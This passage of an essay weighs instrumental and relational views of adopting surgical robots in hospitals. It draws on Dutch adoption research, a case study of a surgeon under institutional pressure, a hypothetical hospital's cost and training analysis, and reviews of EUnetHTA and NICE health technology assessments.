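But someone has to decide how much an hour of surgical practice is worth in patient health. Suppose a robot gives 250 patients a year an average of 0.02 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) each, or about a week in full health, for a total of five QALYs. Suppose it also takes away 300 hours of operating time from trainees. The robot's benefit is greater than the loss if an hour of practice is worth less than 5/300 of a QALY, or about six days in full health. Researchers could estimate that value by following the trainees' later patients, but this would take perhaps ten years, and the hospital has to decide now. Putting everything on one scale also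 means that any consideration can be outweighed. If patients who believed the robot was infallible were calmer and recovered slightly faster, leaving them misinformed could score higher on a simple count.

A second way is to treat some relations as mattering in themselves. A hospital can weigh honesty or good teamwork for its own sake, even when it improves nobody's health. Or it can treat certain relations as limits that it may not cross, however large the gain. A limit would rule out leaving patients misinformed, even for the sake of a faster recovery. Most of the writers Haltaufderheide and colleagues reviewed already accept at least one limit, since they think it must always be possible to hold someone responsible.

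People may wrongly treat whatever they are used to as a limit. Some old relations in the operating room, such as the hierarchy that lets a surgeon dismiss a warning, don't deserve protection. A rule that guaranteed trainees time at the controls regardless of the risk would injure patients. A reasonable test is whether someone would be wronged even if everything turned out well. A misled patient would be wronged, but a nurse whose duties changed with training and her agreement would not.

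The third way is to use each view for a different question. A hospital could use the instrumental view to decide whether to use the robot for a given operation, and the relational view to decide how to bring it into the department. This is the easiest way to put into practice, and it fits the idea that each view suits different goals. But the two questions depend on each other, because whether patients benefit depends on who operates and how much practice they get. If a hospital considers how the team will work only after buying the robot, it may find problems that would have been a good reason not to buy it.

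The best approach is probably for a hospital to set a few limits, measure what it can of the rest, and use both views from the start to work out which questions to ask.

### How buying a robot came to seem inevitable

Hospitals don't always deliberate carefully before they buy a surgical robot. In a 2014 study, Abrishami, Boer and Horstman tried to explain why Dutch hospitals adopted the da Vinci so quickly when its benefits were in dispute. The Netherlands had five at the end of 2007 and 19 by February 2014. Yet the national guidelines on prostate cancer found no difference in cancer results between robotic, laparoscopic and open surgery, and only slightly fewer complications and functional problems with the robot.

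The researchers drew on 28 interview sessions from 2009 with urologists, patients, managers, insurers, journalists and others. They looked for "affordances", meaning the promises, meanings and uses that people saw in the robot where they worked. They found five kinds:

- The machine was new and precise, and had an impressive name.
- It gave surgeons and universities something to publish. One academic urologist called research a main goal of the purchase.
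- It helped hospitals compete with their neighbours.
- National policy made it easy to adopt. Hospitals needed no special licence, and basic insurance covered the operation.
- It made a good story for newspapers and hospital websites, which seldom mentioned the uncertainties.

The people involved each had a sensible reason to want the robot, and each person's decision put pressure on the next. A urologist near the border was losing patients to Belgium and Germany and said, "I am forced to operate with the robot." Insurers paid 30–40% extra per operation, partly because it was good for their image. Together, these reasons made buying the robot seem like a "no-brainer", and many interviewees described a pressure rather than a choice.

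The study shows that the relational view also applies outside the operating room, because the robot changed how hospitals, insurers and patients dealt with one another. It doesn't show that weighing benefits and harms is a mistake, and a defender of the instrumental view could say that Dutch hospitals should have done more of it. The study explains why they didn't, and a hospital that knows about these pressures has a better chance of resisting them. The researchers chose their interviewees for what they knew, so the study can't be used to estimate how common each motive was.

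Abrishami's later work, written after 15 years of experience with the robot, concluded that more research was unlikely to end the dispute. People had moved from lacking evidence to disagreeing about it, and the studies often didn't address what mattered to those involved. That conclusion was too pessimistic for some operations, since the REAL trial has strengthened the case for robotic surgery in rectal cancer, but a cancer trial can't settle how hospitals ought to compete.

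### Pressure after the purchase

*Should Organizational Investment in Robotic Surgical Technology Ever Influence Surgeons’ Decisions* (Rosen and Edelman, 2023) describes the pressure on a fictional surgeon, Dr M. University Hospital wants to hire her for her robotic skills. The marketing director wants to feature her in advertisements, and the hospital offers her two full days of operating time with the robot. She worries that she will gradually lose the freedom to choose open or laparoscopic surgery for patients who need it.

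Rosen and Edelman advise surgeons to recommend whatever they expect to work best, regardless of the hospital's finances. They add that the financial pressure to use the robot is often based on a mistake, because using it more can increase the hospital's losses. The hospital pays up to $2.5 million for the robot and $150,000 to $200,000 a year for service, no matter how often surgeons use it. Each operation adds the cost of instruments, and Medicare and many private insurers pay nothing extra for using a robot.

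The advice is right, but it leaves most of the work to a surgeon who is still negotiating for her job, and it may be hard to follow. DOTmed's *Are doctors biased about the pros and cons of robotic surgery?* describes a study of 252 appointments about prostate cancer at four American Veterans Affairs centres. Doctors were more likely to call robotic surgery superior if their own centre had a robot, although surgeons there had no financial incentive to prefer it. Some of them may have had better results with the robot. Still, a surgeon's opinion can depend on the available equipment even when money is not a factor.

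The hospital could do more than Dr M can. It could let her use her two days for any kind of surgery, leave the number of robotic cases out of her appraisal, and advertise her results instead of the machine. Smyth, Deveney and Sade note in *Who Should Adopt Robotic Surgery, and When?* that some people call the robot a useful addition to surgery, while others call it mostly a marketing tool. It can be both, so the hospital has good reason to keep its marketing director out of hiring.

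### A hospital considers its first robot

A hypothetical American hospital has no surgical robot. Its surgeons remove 30 cancers of the middle or lower rectum, 70 prostates and 100 gallbladders each year. A larger hospital 90 minutes away has an experienced robotic team.

At the highest price Rosen and Edelman give, and with service at $175,000 a year, the machine would cost $3.725 million over seven years, or about $532,000 a year, excluding instruments. If the surgeons used it for all 200 operations, it would cost about $2,660 per operation. But the evidence gives little reason to use it for gallbladder operations and some reason not to. Without those, the cost per operation would double to about $5,320.

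The finance director might suggest including the gallbladder removals to bring the average down, but this plan would be wrong on both views. The hospital would still owe the same $532,000. If each robotic gallbladder removal cost $1,000 more than a laparoscopic one, with no extra payment, the hospital would lose another $100,000 a year. Patients would also be having robotic surgery so that the machine looked busy, which is a clear case of reverse adoption.

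REAL's results imply that about 42 robotic operations for rectal cancer would prevent one recurrence. If the local surgeons did as well as REAL's, which is unlikely at first, the robot would prevent about five recurrences in seven years. The prostate patients would probably lose less blood and go home sooner, with similar function two years later. On the instrumental view, the hospital should probably not buy the robot. It could offer to refer the rectal patients to the larger hospital and spend the money on something else. A commentary on cancer surgery for women (Healio, 2018) recommends training and hiring surgeons skilled in ordinary keyhole surgery, though LACC shows that keyhole surgery can also be the wrong operation.

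Relational considerations partly favour buying the robot. Patients sent to the larger hospital have to travel, and the surgeon who sees them afterwards won't be the one who operated. The local surgeons and trainees would also lose 30 difficult operations a year. The hospital can reduce some of these disadvantages, for example by arranging for the distant surgeon to meet patients in town. Whichever way the board decides, the hospital can't reasonably keep patients by failing to mention the larger hospital. Many patients will accept the journey for a lower risk of recurrence, and others won't.

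Now suppose a donor offers to pay for the machine and seven years of service. The largest cost disappears, and the board has to decide whether to accept and on what terms.

| Decision | Instrumental view | Relational view | Do they disagree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | Will patients here do better? Needs trials, local case numbers and running costs. Accept, for rectal and prostate operations only. | Whose work and choices will change? Needs talks with staff, patients and the larger hospital. Accept, if nobody has to keep the machine busy. | No |
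| Training | How soon will surgeons be proficient? Needs each surgeon's results over time. Give the operations to a few surgeons. | Who will be able to operate in ten years? Needs trainees' time at the controls and tests of open surgery. Reserve operations for trainees. | Yes |
| Staffing | Is the team safe? Needs complications and delays. Use any properly trained assistant. | Can the assistant speak up and stop the surgeon? Needs observation and interviews. Keep the same people together. | Only if a stable team costs more and prevents no measurable harm |
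| Consent | Can the patient choose the better operation? Needs the surgeon's results and those of the alternatives. Disclose both. | Does the patient know who does what? Needs the patient's own explanation. Correct every important misunderstanding. | Only over false beliefs that affect neither health nor choice |
| Review | Are patients doing better? Needs complications, recurrences and costs. Stop if they aren't. | What can the department no longer do? Needs console logs, interviews and emergency drills. Change course if skills decline. | Yes, if patients do well while skills decline |

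The disagreement about training is the most immediate. Rosen and Edelman want hospitals to build a department and "spread the wealth" among several surgeons instead of collecting individual robotic surgeons. That makes sense where there are plenty of operations. At the University of California, San Diego, according to figures they cite, the number of surgeons using the robot rose from 12 to 28 in ten years, but operations rose from 120 to 586, so the average surgeon went from 10 a year to about 21. This hospital has only 100 suitable operations. If ten surgeons shared them, each would do ten a year, half the minimum that the urologists' society recommends.

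If four surgeons shared the robot, each would do 25 operations a year. If trainees then did most of the console work in a quarter of the operations, each surgeon would be left with fewer than 19. With three surgeons, one for bowels and two for prostates, each would still do between 22 and 27 after the trainees' share. The conflict between practice for surgeons and practice for trainees therefore arises partly from including a fourth surgeon. The board can set a minimum of 20 operations a year for each surgeon, because patients shouldn't have a surgeon who is out of practice, and adjust the trainees' share as results come in. The drawback of using three surgeons is that nobody can cover for the bowel surgeon during holidays.

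The board should also decide how to respond to declining skills before the robot arrives. It could require each surgeon to do a minimum number of open operations or supervised drills a year, and pause the robotic work of any surgeon who falls short. A year later, when patients are doing well and the donor has been publicly recognized, everyone will have a reason to relax the requirement.

Rosen and Edelman point out another weakness in the usual rules. Surgeons often do their observed operations on simple cases and then receive permission for every robotic procedure in their field. This hospital could instead grant permission for each type of procedure separately. It could also refuse to offer anyone the two robot days a week that Dr M's hospital offered. At two operations a day, those days would create about 200 places a year for 100 suitable patients, and someone would fill the rest with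 unsuitable cases such as gallbladder removals.

### Do official assessments already use both views?

Health services often make such decisions with the help of health technology assessment, a formal review of what a treatment does and whether it is worth paying for. EUnetHTA's *HTA Core Model*, a European framework, gives assessors standard questions, guidance on answering them, and a common format for the answers. Its nine domains include safety, effectiveness, costs, ethics, organisation, and patient and social aspects. The ethics domain can accommodate both views. According to *Quality assessment of ethics analyses for health technology assessment*, its methods include principlism, which applies general principles such as beneficence, and the study of how society shapes technology.

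So the framework already has a place for nearly every question in the table above. It doesn't include a way to combine the answers, though, so readers of a report made up of questions and answers have to do that themselves. One available method, wide reflective equilibrium, comes closer to providing a way. People adjust their principles, their judgments about particular cases and their background beliefs until these fit together. A study summarised in EUPATI's *Additional resources* found this method better suited to complex treatments than principlism or reasoning from past cases, because it is more flexible. That flexibility also means that two careful committees could reach different conclusions.

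In practice, health technology assessors seldom give serious attention to ethical, social and organisational aspects, according to a 2016 European report. David Banta, an early leader of the field in the United States, cites the report in his foreword to Abrishami's thesis.

NICE's *Robot-assisted surgery for soft tissue procedures* (2025), a British assessment, does better than that, but unevenly. NICE advises the National Health Service on which treatments to use. The assessment allows hospitals to use five robotic systems for three years while the makers collect more evidence. It leaves out prostate removal, where robotic surgery is already established practice. Such machines cost between £500,000 and £1.5 million, according to The Engineer's *NICE approves 11 robotic surgery systems*.

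Much of the assessment treats the robots as instruments. NICE's reviewers gave priority to 20 comparative studies, only one of them a randomised trial, and found results broadly similar to those of ordinary keyhole surgery. They expected the robots to cost more than they saved within a year. But the robots could plausibly be worth the money if patients gained at least 0.1 quality-adjusted life years, or 36.5 days in full health, over a longer period.

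The committee also heard many points that fit the relational view. Experts said that trainees may get few chances to operate because the surgeon doesn't need their help, that surgeons might lose other skills, and that a robotic team needs a different mix of expertise. Patient groups worried about travel and waiting times. NICE requires training for the whole team and warns that where hospitals place the machines could worsen existing inequalities.

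The list of evidence that the makers must help to produce then leaves out most of the concerns about working relations. It includes complications, quality of life, costs, learning curves and the surgeon's comfort at the console, but not how the team communicates, how much trainees operate, or what patients understand. When NICE reviews its decision after three years, it may therefore have data on surgeons' comfort but only opinions about how much practice trainees have lost.

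Another British study, REINFORCE, could help. It was under way when NICE published its guidance, and it introduces robotic surgery at hospitals in stages, in random order, so it could detect changes that affect a whole department. Its process evaluation examines how the new service works in practice, and NICE could ask for those findings alongside the complication rates.
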